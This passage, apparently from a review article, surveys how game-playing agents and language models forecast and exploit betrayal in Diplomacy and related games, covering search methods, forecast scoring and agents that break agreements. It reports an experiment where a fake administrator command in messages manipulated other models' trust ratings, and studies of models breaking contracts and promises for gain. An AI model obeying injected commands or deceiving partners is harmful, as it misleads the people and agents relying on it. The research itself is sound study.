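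Diplomacy has too many moves for an exact solution, so Jacob and colleagues consider only up to 30 of the most likely moves for each player under the human policy. In each of many rounds, every player draws a move from its current policy, checks how well each of its other moves would have done against the moves the others drew, and shifts probability towards the better ones, while the anchor pulls its policy back. The result is the average policy over all rounds. A's forecast of B therefore depends on B's forecast of A, which is not the case within a turn in Sampled Best Response.

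The researchers tested the method on human moves from 226 games without negotiation and in 700 games against agents that only imitated people. With λ = 0.1, the algorithm predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as high in play. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than similar searches without a human anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

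Search improves on imitation mainly in playing strength. In chess, it raised accuracy in predicting the moves of fairly strong amateurs from 53.2% to 54.3%, but in Diplomacy it did not clearly predict moves better than the imitation network. Someone who only wanted to predict a typical person's next move could use that network alone. An agent that also has to find a strong move benefits from search, because it can play better without assuming that people play like machines.

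Assuming that they do is a serious mistake. Jacob and colleagues also tested two agents that had learned by playing against themselves, which predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders correctly. Kramár and colleagues' networks started from human games too, but nothing in their later training kept their play close to that of humans. These networks may therefore predict people's moves poorly, even though they work well among agents of their own kind.

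Jacob and colleagues' experiments involved no promises, so they don't show how much a person's promise should change a forecast. Meta later built a version of the method into Cicero, which does negotiate with people.

### Everything after the next turn

Sampled Best Response and the Diplomacy version of piKL-Hedge both search only one turn ahead, so the value function has to account for everything that happens later.

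A betrayal can take two turns. For example, B could move a fleet from the North Sea into the English Channel. This breaks no peace agreement, because the Channel is not a supply centre and no French unit is there, but on the next turn B can attack Brest. A's simulation ends while B's fleet is still in the Channel, so A will recognise the danger only if its value function scores that position lower. If the value function has learned that a foreign fleet in the Channel often comes before the loss of Brest, A may keep its own fleet at home. Otherwise A will treat the move as harmless, and drawing more samples of the coming turn won't help.

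An experiment by Anthony and colleagues suggests how much depends on this number. They had one agent use Sampled Best Response against six agents that played moves straight from a network. When the networks came from reinforcement learning, the searching agent won about 38% of its games in one such match, far above the 14.3% that an equal share among seven players would give. When the policy and value function came only from imitating human games, it won about 16% against six copies of the plain network. In the reverse match, one copy of the plain network won 28% of its games against six agents that added search to it, so the search had apparently made those six weaker.

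The researchers suspect that a value function learned from human games misjudges positions in games between networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jacob and colleagues also used a value network trained on human games, yet their search made agents much stronger. The two teams used different networks and different ways of combining the samples, and either difference might matter. The result does show that looking one turn ahead can hurt an agent if it misjudges the resulting positions.

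Promises make the problem harder. Kramár and colleagues took their value function from agents trained without communication and kept it fixed when they added negotiation, so it has no input for what the players promised each other. If B takes Brest, the function returns the same values whether or not B had promised to stay out, as long as the board and recent orders are the same. But if B broke a promise, A may refuse to deal with B again. An agent that relies on this value function alone accounts for what a betrayal gains on the board but not for the loss of a partner's trust, so it will tend to overrate betrayal as an option for itself.

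### Asking a language model what the others intend

A language model can read the promises and history that these networks leave out, as well as excuses and threats that no formal agreement could express. In the system that Duffy and colleagues built for Diplomacy, each model receives a written description of the board, including the nearest enemy units and the supply centres within reach. It also gets every power's orders from previous rounds, with their results, and a private diary in which it records its plans. After each round of negotiation, the model rates its relationship with every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

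This approach replaces a calculation over sampled moves with a judgement in words. A model playing France could note that England promised peace, made the same promise to Germany last year, and moved its fleet into the Channel anyway. It could then lower England's rating from "friendly" to "unfriendly" and keep its own fleet in Brest. Nobody has to train a new policy for each kind of promise or decide in advance which facts matter.

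Models generally rated a power less favourably as its military grew, which is sensible because a larger neighbour can do more damage. But a rating doesn't give the probability of any particular order. "Friendly" might mean that England has a 60% chance of leaving Brest alone or a 90% chance, and A's decision may depend on which. A researcher could ask the model for a probability instead, but would then have to check it against what England did.

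If an agent uses its rivals' messages to predict their moves, those rivals can manipulate its predictions through what they write. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its standing. They allowed one phase of negotiation and ran 20 trials of each of six methods of persuasion. Lies and sincere apologies both changed the other powers' ratings of Turkey much more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness did.

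In one of the six methods, Turkey's messages included a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. This worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and it moved the ratings more than twice as far, although Turkey had done nothing on the board to earn this trust. A policy network like Anthony and colleagues' would not have been affected, because it can't read messages. The experiment used a single small model, Mistral-Small, for all the powers Turkey had to persuade, so larger models may be harder to fool.

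Language models are also difficult opponents to predict because their instructions can change their play so much. With Duffy and colleagues' original prompt, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders told a unit to hold. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand aggression, this fell to 24.1%. A rival that had learned the model's habits under the first prompt would have expected it to hold far more often than it did under the second. The researchers also found that some models changed their strategies dramatically when they faced stronger opponents. A fixed policy used to predict a model's orders would miss both effects unless it took account of the prompt and the other players.

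Knowing what a model intends may not be enough to predict its orders. In the same study, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. If a model's next attempt is also invalid, the system makes the unit hold. A model playing England might sincerely promise to support France into Burgundy but fail to write a valid order, and France would lose the attack. To predict England's orders, France would have to estimate how often England makes such mistakes as well as how often it lies.

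## How can one measure whether an agent foresees a betrayal?

France can predict England's orders by sampling moves, by assuming that England plays like a typical person, or by asking a language model. Counting wins would not reliably measure how well each method predicts, because an agent can win many games without foreseeing anything.

### Winning without foresight

In the Brest example, an agent that always keeps its fleet at home never loses Brest to a lone English attack, even if it doesn't predict the attack. If it also handles its armies well, it may win more often than a rival that predicts every attack but fights badly.

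Good and bad forecasts can also lead to the same move, and so to the same result, if they fall on the same side of A's 58% threshold. Luck makes results an even less reliable measure of forecast quality. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) points out that a poor decision at cards can still win the hand.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) distinguished playing well from predicting well in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose between two moves. The seeker gains a point if the moves match and loses one if they differ, and the hider does the reverse. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each move an opponent could make.

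Training on good moves raised the average result of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker. A variant that also had to write out its view of the opponent improved too, but it did not learn to predict its opponent well. On six recorded games, the squared error of its forecasts was about two and a half times that of forecasting 50% every round.

### Scoring moves

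A more direct test compares the orders an agent predicts with the orders the other player writes. *Order accuracy* is the share of individual orders that the agent predicts correctly. A stricter measure counts a prediction as correct only if all of the player's orders match. If England has five units and France has an independent 80% chance of predicting each order correctly, France will get the whole set right about 33% of the time.

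Neither measure scores betrayals separately. Suppose England promises peace, then sends one fleet into Brest while its other four units do what everyone expected. A forecast that missed only the attack would score 80% on single orders and zero on the whole set. A forecast that included the attack but got one harmless move wrong would get the same scores.

If an agent gives a probability to each of B's possible moves, it can get a forecast of betrayal by adding up the moves that the agreement forbids:

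P(breach) = Σ π_B(s, a), summed over all moves a outside R_B.

For the cautious agent described earlier, the only forbidden move was the attack on Brest, so its forecast of a breach is 0.20. The sum is meaningful only if the policy takes the promise into account.

### Scoring probabilities

One attack doesn't prove a forecast of 0.20 wrong, so researchers need to score many such forecasts together. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

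Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_t − y_t)², summed over N forecasts.

Here p_t is the forecast probability of a breach, and y_t is 1 if the player broke the agreement and 0 if it kept it. Suppose A forecasts an 80% chance that B will attack:

- If B attacks, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If B keeps the peace, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the probability it believes. If B has a 30% chance of attacking, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%.

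A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts. Players should break about one in five of the agreements to which it gives a 20% chance of a breach. But a calibrated forecaster may be no help in choosing a move. If B breaks 30% of its agreements, an agent that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but A can't use its forecasts to decide which of B's promises to doubt.

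Suppose a second agent forecasts a 10% chance of betrayal for half of the agreements and 50% for the other half, and betrayals occur at those rates. It is also calibrated, but it scores 0.17. More importantly, its forecasts let A trust B in the first group, where B keeps its word 90% of the time, and guard Brest in the second, where B does so only 50% of the time, less than the 58% that A needs. Forecasters call this ability to tell cases apart *resolution*.

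### Why rare betrayals are hard to flag

Some detectors raise an alarm instead of giving a probability. Suppose players make 1,000 agreements and break 50 of them, and a detector catches 80% of the breaches but also wrongly flags 10% of the kept agreements.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players break the agreement | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Players keep the agreement | 95 | 855 | 950 |
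| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right. Kept agreements outnumber broken ones 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 4% of kept agreements while still catching 80% of the breaches.

Overall accuracy is misleading here because the detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 agreements correctly, while one that never raises an alarm would classify 950 correctly. Researchers should instead report the share of breaches a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

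An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. Here, the estimated chance of a breach rises from 5% to 30% if the alarm sounds and falls to about 1% if it doesn't. After an alarm, B still has a 70% chance of keeping its word, so A should trust B if trust requires at least a 58% chance. If losing Brest would be disastrous and trust requires 72%, A should guard against a breach.

A poor forecaster can also score well when breaches are rare. If an agent forecasts a 5% chance of a breach for each of these agreements, its Brier score will be 0.0475. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a score of 0.096 for human superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on a benchmark of general questions. The agent gets a better (lower) score only because its questions are easier, since the answer is nearly always "no". A fair test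 would compare an agent's score with that of a constant forecast for the same agreements.

An agent's own choices can also distort its forecasting record. If A foresees a betrayal and turns down the agreement, B never gets the chance to break it, and one of A's best forecasts goes unscored. Researchers can avoid this by asking for forecasts on recorded games, as Xie and colleagues did, since the answers can't change what happens next. The drawback is that the forecasts have no consequences for the agent.

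### Taking the forecasts away

An agent might predict well but ignore its own predictions. To test whether it uses them, researchers can remove or scramble the predictions and see whether the agent does worse. Scrambling is usually the better test, because it changes only the content of the information the agent receives, not its kind or format.

Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what its opponent really expected it to do next in 54 decisions from six recorded matches. The model chose the better move 96.3% of the time with this information, compared with 66.7% when it relied on its own estimates. When the researchers shuffled the true expectations, the model lost an average of 0.30 points more per decision than it did with the correct ones, in a game where each round is worth one point. It also did worse than with its own estimates, so it was using the content of the expectations it was given.

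The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 can use a good account of its opponent when researchers supply one. In a separate test on 24 matches, the model had to estimate the opponent's expectations from the history of play, and its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%.

Results are harder to interpret when researchers only remove the forecasts. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models played Werewolf, in which three of the nine players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. A separate program estimated each player's role and showed its estimates to the models. The werewolves' opponents won 39% of 200 games with these estimates and 20.5% of 200 matched games without them.

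The content of the estimates may not be why the models won more. Their choices matched the program's leading suspect only about 21% of the time. The werewolves' opponents also benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the opponents did. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause open. More games with scrambled estimates could show whether the content mattered.

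One can also ask an agent what it believes and check whether its move makes sense if that belief is true. Kingston and colleagues tried this with three small language models in five two-player games, including simple forms of poker. The models gave 39% to 53% of their probability to moves that were best under their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. That connection is weak, but the researchers asked for the belief separately, after the move, so the models may have acted on a belief they didn't state. Larger models may also be more consistent.

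### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, asked language models for forecasts during play. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced its intentions in public and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

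The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne placed on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. In this table, a forecast or a signal counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the action taken.

| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts that matched | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Own signals that matched its actions |
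|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression, by 43 points on average, and Gemini too much, by 55. Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

The matches are less impressive than they look because the scale is uneven. Limited border incursions score 50 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that predicted incursions would still get credit if its rival launched an all-out conventional war. A state that announced incursions and then launched such a war would also count as having matched its signal. Near the top of the scale, a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning are neighbouring actions, but they are 100 points apart.

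A signal is also weaker than an agreement, since the other side gives nothing in return, and doing less than one threatened is hardly a betrayal. Claude went at least 50 points beyond its signals on 18% of turns, Gemini on 24% and GPT-5.2 on 10%. An opponent would want more than these averages, because Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but 70% of its actions at middling levels of escalation went further than it had announced.

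The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint, and on turn 18 it threatened a nuclear attack but used only conventional forces. Gemini predicted another conventional attack on the next turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 launched multiple nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated them to all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. But by his own account, GPT-5.2 had signalled the same nuclear campaign it chose, so Gemini failed to predict a move that its rival had announced. Gemini had relied on the earlier pattern, much as a partner might rely on the spotless record of Kramár and colleagues' deviator.

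It is unclear how far the average errors reflect such games. Payne's main text presents them as results from games without a deadline, but his appendix gives the same figures for all 21 games.

The results also show that winning is a poor measure of foresight. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. Payne attributes the change to the model's greater willingness to escalate, and there is no sign that it had become much better at forecasting.

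Every crisis had only two sides, so neither had to consider whether its opponent had made a secret deal with a third power, or which of several neighbours would attack first. In Diplomacy, France has to consider both of these.

### Games with more than two players

Researchers have long measured how well programs predict orders in Diplomacy. The self-trained agents that Jacob and colleagues tested in 2021 correctly predicted fewer than 40% of human orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a network that learned by imitating people and remains a strong baseline.

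*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared DipNet with recent language models on 1,000 positions from seven-player games between people who played without negotiating. Each model saw the board and one player's orders and predicted everyone else's. The last column covers only turns on which units move and fight, and a prediction counts as correct there only if it leads to exactly the same board as the real orders.

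| Forecaster | Single orders predicted correctly | Whole board correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 20.7% | 0.1% |
| Each unit's most common order | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Diplomacy records | 30.7% | 1.8% |
| DipNet | 45.9% | 0.1% |

GPT-6-Sol did slightly worse than a rule that always predicts a unit's most common order, and less than half as well as a 2019 network. But the researchers gave the language models neither a map nor a list of legal orders, and ran the two GPT-6 models with low reasoning effort. These models might do much better with the detailed board descriptions that Duffy and colleagues provide.

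The two measures also rank the forecasters differently. DipNet is by far the best at predicting single orders, but it almost never gets the whole board right. Carrying out the known player's orders and leaving every other unit in place does better, getting the whole board right 1.9% of the time. This may be because the few boards that any forecaster gets exactly right are those where little happens.

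Better forecasts of other players' orders would help an agent choose its moves. Ni and colleagues had an agent choose among up to ten candidate moves, using a trained language model to predict the outcome of each. Considering more candidates helped the agent capture more supply centres when the model was given the other players' orders, but made almost no difference when the model had to predict them.

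The researchers also tested whether reading messages helps, using games in which people negotiated. GPT-6-Sol predicted the exact next board 8.9% of the time without messages and 11.1% with them. When the researchers blanked out the text, it was right 10.2% of the time, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on what the players had written. The test may understate the value of messages, since 44% of the cases contained none.

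None of these figures measures how well an agent foresees betrayal, because the scoring doesn't separate orders that broke a promise from other orders. Duffy and colleagues did check language models' promises against their next orders, but the resulting betrayal rates measure how often players broke promises, not whether the recipients expected it. Gao and colleagues' program estimated players' hidden roles, not their moves. We know of no published test in which language models estimate how likely a particular player is to break a particular promise in a game with three or more players and are scored on their answers, though one may exist.

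Order accuracy is a poor substitute for testing directly whether an agent foresees a betrayal. A model that correctly predicts only a fifth of all orders might still be good at judging promises, because it would see the promise and only have to predict whether the player will keep it. It might also do worse on promises than on orders, because a player planning a betrayal has a reason to hide it.

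## When does breaking an agreement pay?

A player that can predict its partner's orders can use the prediction to protect itself against betrayal or to betray its partner. Kramár and colleagues studied this in 2022 with agents that at first had to keep every agreement and later were free to break them. The first set of games measured what agreements are worth when every player keeps them, and the second measured how much more a player can win by breaking agreements that its partners keep.

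### Two ways to reach an agreement

The agents exchange formal offers instead of sentences, and the researchers tested two procedures for doing so.

In the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, each pair of players has only one possible agreement, which in these experiments is a one-turn peace. Each player offers peace to any of the other six it chooses, and two players are at peace if each has offered it to the other. A player can be at peace with several others, and its orders must respect every agreement. If France made peace with England, Germany and Italy, it could not attack any of its neighbours that turn and would have to look for neutral centres.

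In the *Propose-Choose* protocol, an agreement specifies every order for both players. Each of the seven players first proposes at most one agreement to each of the others, so a player may have up to twelve to consider, six of its own and six from others. Each player then chooses one, and two players have an agreement only if they choose the same one. Because each player can have only one partner, at most three pairs can form, and at least one player is left without an agreement.

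France and England could both want to work together but fail to agree because each chose its own proposal. Players can therefore indicate that they would accept either proposal. If both players would accept either proposal but each prefers a different one, the program picks one at random.

Players also compete for partners. If France proposes a deal that mostly benefits France, England will probably choose a better offer from Germany. France therefore has to predict which deals England would accept, as well as which moves England would make.

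### When is peace worth having?

Under Mutual Proposal, an agent only has to decide whether peace with each of the other players would improve its own chances. It uses Restriction Simulation Sampling, which simulates the coming turn many times without the agreement and then again with it. The agent first draws everyone's moves from their usual policies, then keeps the same moves but redraws any by the two partners that would break the peace.

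Suppose player A (France) is considering peace with player B (England) and runs four simulations.

| Simulation | What happens without peace | A's value without peace | A's value with peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither attacks the other | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | B takes Brest | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 3 | A takes London | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Neither attacks the other | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean | | 0.140 | 0.145 |

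Peace protects A in the second simulation but leaves it without London in the third. The protection is worth slightly more than London, so A offers peace. A doesn't need to work out whether B would benefit too, because B makes its own comparison and peace requires both offers. Reusing the simulations matters because, with a completely new set, chance alone could easily produce a difference as small as 0.005.

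### How to choose between deals

Propose-Choose allows far more deals than an agent could check, because a deal can pair any complete set of orders for one side with any set for the other. The agents therefore use Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, which draws many candidate moves from each partner's policy, keeps the most promising ones and considers every pairing. Keeping ten moves for each side would give 100 deals to compare.

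A move is promising if it is good for both partners, though the agent gives its partner's value less weight than its own. The agent also adjusts for differences in strength. If agent A has a 20% chance of winning and its partner B has 5%, A multiplies B's value by four before applying the lower weight. Otherwise, a weak partner's gains would hardly affect the ranking, and A would keep proposing deals that B had no reason to accept.

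To choose among the remaining deals, the agents use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let d_A and d_B be the two players' values under a deal, and d_A⁰ and d_B⁰ their values without one. The solution is the deal with the largest product

(d_A − d_A⁰) × (d_B − d_B⁰),

where a player that would lose by the deal counts as gaining zero. Suppose that without a deal both A and B have a 0.14 chance of winning.

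| Deal | A's value | B's value | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Y | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Z | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 | None | 0 |

The rule selects Y. Deals X and Y both add 0.08 to the partners' combined chances, but Y splits the gain equally, which makes the product larger. Deal Z adds more in total, but B would refuse it because B does better with no deal.

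The rule doesn't always favour an equal split. A deal worth 0.25 to A and 0.17 to B would beat Y, with a product of 0.0033, because compared with Y, A would gain a lot and B would lose only 0.01.

Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never selects a deal if another would be better for both sides, and it treats players in identical positions alike. Changing the units in which one player measures its gains doesn't change which deal is selected, since that multiplies every product by the same number. Nor does removing a deal that the rule would not have selected. Kramár and colleagues chose the rule partly because players are more likely to accept a balanced offer. Their agents can only approximate it, since they compare a sample of deals using estimated values.

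Deal Y raises A and B's combined chance of winning from 28% to 36%, so the other five players' combined chance falls from 72% to 64%.

### What could each player get elsewhere?

A's fallback rises above 0.14 if another player offers it a better deal. If Germany offers A an agreement worth 0.17, A gains only 0.01 more from deal Y and 0.03 more from deal X. The product for Y falls to 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 and the product for X to 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, so the rule now selects X. B has to accept a smaller share because it is competing with Germany for A's help.

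An outside offer can change a bargain even if nobody accepts it. In an example from *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2010), two traders can share a profit of 2. On their own, they would take 1 each. If one can also trade with a third person for a profit of 1, the balanced split becomes 1.5 and 0.5, and the third person gets nothing. The trader with the alternative could get as much as 1 elsewhere, so that trader gets 1 plus half of the remaining 1.

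Kramár and colleagues' agents use a similar process to estimate everyone's fallback before they propose anything. Each agent simulates negotiations between all 21 pairs of players. It first assumes that nobody makes a deal, then finds the deal with the highest Nash product for each pair. Next, it updates each player's fallback to reflect the best deal that player could make with somebody else. The new fallbacks may change which deals look best, so the agent repeats the calculation.

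At each step, the agent moves its estimates only part of the way towards the new values. If it moved them fully, the imagined players might all turn to the same attractive partner in one round and abandon it in the next. Bayati and colleagues observed similar oscillations in their own model, where partial updates remove them. They also proved that their process settles quickly whenever a balanced outcome exists. The proof doesn't extend to Diplomacy, because it assumes that partners can divide their profit in any proportion, while Diplomacy players can only choose among the moves on the board.

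The agent uses these imagined deals to decide what to offer and what to accept, but not to choose its orders. Once the proposals are in, it favors its own gain more. Among the partners who could offer it a mutually beneficial deal, it picks the one whose highest-scoring deal benefits the agent most.

### Agreements that nobody can break

Earlier research often used settings where players could not break agreements. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a Diplomacy negotiator that could not cheat because the competition software did not allow players to go back on a deal. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two players who offer identical contracts can then make only the moves they promised. According to the paper, binding agreements that cover every eventuality make trust trivial.

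Kramár and colleagues' first experiments also made agreements binding. The researchers mixed one to six negotiating agents with silent ones and ran 10,000 games for each setting. All the agents used the same policy network and chose moves by Sampled Best Response, so they differed only in their ability to negotiate. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal.

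The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners. It should therefore be largest with six negotiators and one silent player. In that case, if the seven players' chances add up to 100%, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent player 6.3%. Each negotiator does only slightly better than an equal share of 14.3%, while the silent player gets less than half that share. If all seven could negotiate, their average would be 14.3%.

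The 2020 study found something similar on a smaller scale. It trained two agents that could sign contracts alongside a third that couldn't. The first two eliminated the third and shared a draw.

Propose-Choose probably gives a larger advantage because it lets players coordinate an attack, while a peace agreement only stops them from attacking each other. The researchers note that Mutual Proposal might do better with another type of agreement. Excluding the silent players also helped the negotiators under Propose-Choose, because they never wasted their one choice on a player that couldn't answer.

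### Two agents that break their word

The researchers then let agents break their agreements and introduced two kinds of deviator. Both negotiate exactly like the honest agents, which the paper calls Baseline Negotiators, and behave differently only when they choose their orders.

The *Simple Deviator* chooses its orders as if it had made no agreement. It may still keep a promise by accident. This can easily happen with a peace agreement, since many moves leave a particular neighbour alone, but it is very unlikely when the agreement fixes every order. It also ignores its partner's promises, which are useful information about what the partner will do.

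The *Conditional Deviator* uses that information. If B is a Conditional Deviator and has an agreement with A, it chooses its orders as follows:

1. Simulate the coming turn on the assumption that A will keep the agreement.
2. Draw candidate moves from B's usual policy, including moves that break the agreement, and find the one with the highest average value.
3. Draw candidates from the moves that keep all of B's agreements, and find the best of those.
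4. Play the move from step 2 if its value is higher. Otherwise, play the one from step 3.

Suppose A and B have no better offers and agree on deal Y. Under this deal, B attacks a German army in Belgium with a fleet from the North Sea. B's other fleet, in the English Channel, supports the attack, and so does A's army in Picardy, in case a second German unit is helping to defend Belgium. With B's Channel fleet busy, A can safely send its fleet from Brest into the Atlantic.

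If B honours the agreement, its chance of winning is 0.18. But B could send its Channel fleet into Brest, which A has just left empty. A's army would still be supporting the attack on Belgium, so B might capture two centres instead of one. In B's simulations, this move gives it a 0.23 chance of winning. The deviation gain is 0.23 − 0.18 = 0.05, so B breaks the agreement.

B would also have broken the agreement for a gain of 0.001. Some breaches with estimated gains this small probably gain nothing, because the values are averages over a limited number of simulations. Under Propose-Choose, B compares the one move that keeps the agreement with many that break it. The highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, which makes breaking the agreement look better than it is.

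Kramár and colleagues again ran 10,000 games for each setting, with one to six deviators and the rest Baseline Negotiators. The Simple Deviator won significantly more often than these honest agents, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did. At three times as often, a single deviator facing six honest rivals would win a third of all games, and each rival would win a ninth.

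According to the paper's introduction, deviators that use "simple algorithms" have an advantage of almost three to one. This probably refers to the Conditional Deviator, since the detailed results give no such figure for the Simple Deviator. That reading also fits Bachrach and Kramár's (2022) summary for general readers, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, which describes only the Conditional Deviator's advantage as overwhelming.

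### Why a reliable partner is worth betraying

B gains from breaking the agreement only if A keeps its promises. Suppose A keeps its fleet in Brest and its army doesn't support the attack on Belgium. If B sends its Channel fleet to Brest, the attack on Brest fails because A's fleet is still there, and the attack on Belgium fails because no one supports it. B would have done better to use the Channel fleet as promised.

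| A's behaviour | B's value if it keeps deal Y | B's value if it breaks deal Y | B's deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps deal Y | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| A stays at home | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

As in the earlier example of an attack on Brest, B should break the agreement only if it estimates a more than 50% chance that A will keep it. The Conditional Deviator assumes this chance is 100% without estimating it. This is correct when A is a Baseline Negotiator, which always keeps its agreements. If A were another deviator, the assumption could lead B into a failed attack.

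A Simple Deviator could miss this opportunity. Suppose its policy for A, which ignores promises, gives A only a 30% chance of making the moves in deal Y and a 70% chance of staying at home. Keeping the deal then appears to be worth 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.159, and breaking it 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.139. Between these two moves, the Simple Deviator would choose to keep the deal, because it underestimates how likely A is to leave Brest empty.

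The Conditional Deviator's larger advantage therefore suggests that the forecast is valuable. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the Conditional Deviator also always considers moves that keep the agreement, while the Simple Deviator may never sample them. A cleaner test would give the Conditional Deviator scrambled versions of its partners' promises and measure how much of its advantage remained. The Simple Deviator's success shows that an agent can profit from breaking agreements even without this forecast. Its partners still restrict their own moves and may support its units, while it remains free to choose whichever move looks best.

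A detailed agreement should be more useful to a betrayer than a vague one. If player A promises player B only peace, B knows that A won't attack but still has to guess where A's fleet will go. If the agreement fixes every order, B knows which provinces A will leave empty and which of B's attacks A will support. The same detail makes Propose-Choose agreements valuable to honest partners.

This reasoning also applies to agreements that last longer than one turn. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines a "rational exploiter" as a player that makes its best response to a partner who complies. In the paper's game, a supplier delivers goods over several weeks in return for scheduled payments. If the customer will pay whatever happens, the supplier earns most by delivering nothing. The language models tested broke contracts in 16% to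 90% of games against partners that complied until betrayed, depending on the model and its role.

### What the deviators and their victims could not do

The Conditional Deviator is a fairly unsophisticated betrayer. It negotiates as if it were going to keep its word and looks for a profitable breach only once it has an agreement, so its breaches are not premeditated.

An agent that planned ahead to break its agreements might propose different deals from the Conditional Deviator. Suppose B would have a 0.26 chance of winning if it broke deal X and a 0.23 chance if it broke deal Y. The Conditional Deviator would still propose Y, because Y has the higher Nash product. An agent that planned ahead would propose X, even though B's chance would be only 0.16 if it honoured the deal. A would also be more likely to accept X, because A's chance of winning if both players honoured the deal would be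 0.20 under X and 0.18 under Y. The experiments may therefore understate how much a player could gain from false promises.

The agreements are also simple. Each involves two players and covers a single turn, so France cannot offer England support this year in return for help next year. Neither protocol, as tested, lets three players plan an attack together or lets anyone make a promise that depends on what Germany does. Agreements in ordinary language can include such terms, but someone then has to decide what the terms require. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate over which tiles on a board they will cover for each other. In some versions, software turns the agreement into a formal contract and enforces it. In another, the agreement remains a conversation, and a judge interprets it when it is time to act.

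The victims' more serious weakness was that they never learned. A Baseline Negotiator treats every agreement as binding, even with a partner that broke the last one. After losing Brest, A could sign another agreement with B on the next turn and lose something else. The researchers also kept the policies and value function fixed, so the honest agents could not become more suspicious from one game to the next. The Conditional Deviator's two- or threefold advantage therefore measures what a player can gain by betraying partners who keep trusting it.

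It also explains why looking only one turn ahead hurt the deviators so little. B's estimate of 0.23 leaves out anything A might do in response, since the value function doesn't account for promises. This omission hardly matters when A is a Baseline Negotiator, which doesn't respond to broken promises. But if A stopped dealing with B or attacked it in revenge, and this reduced B's chance of winning by more than 0.05, B would have done better to keep its promise.

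## Can the threat of retaliation keep agents to their word?

In the second half of their study, Kramár and colleagues enabled the Conditional Deviator's victims to remember broken agreements. They built two types of defensive agent. Both play exactly like the honest agents until a partner breaks an agreement with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

### Refusing to deal

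The *Binary Negotiator* stops dealing with the betrayer. Under Mutual Proposal, it never again offers that player peace, and under Propose-Choose, it never again chooses an agreement with that player. If B breaks a peace agreement with A by taking Brest, B permanently loses A as a partner, but A makes no special effort to attack B.

If B betrays A, B therefore loses whatever it would have gained from later agreements with A. In a 100-turn game, that could mean ninety turns of cooperation if the betrayal comes on turn 10, but almost nothing if it comes on turn 95.

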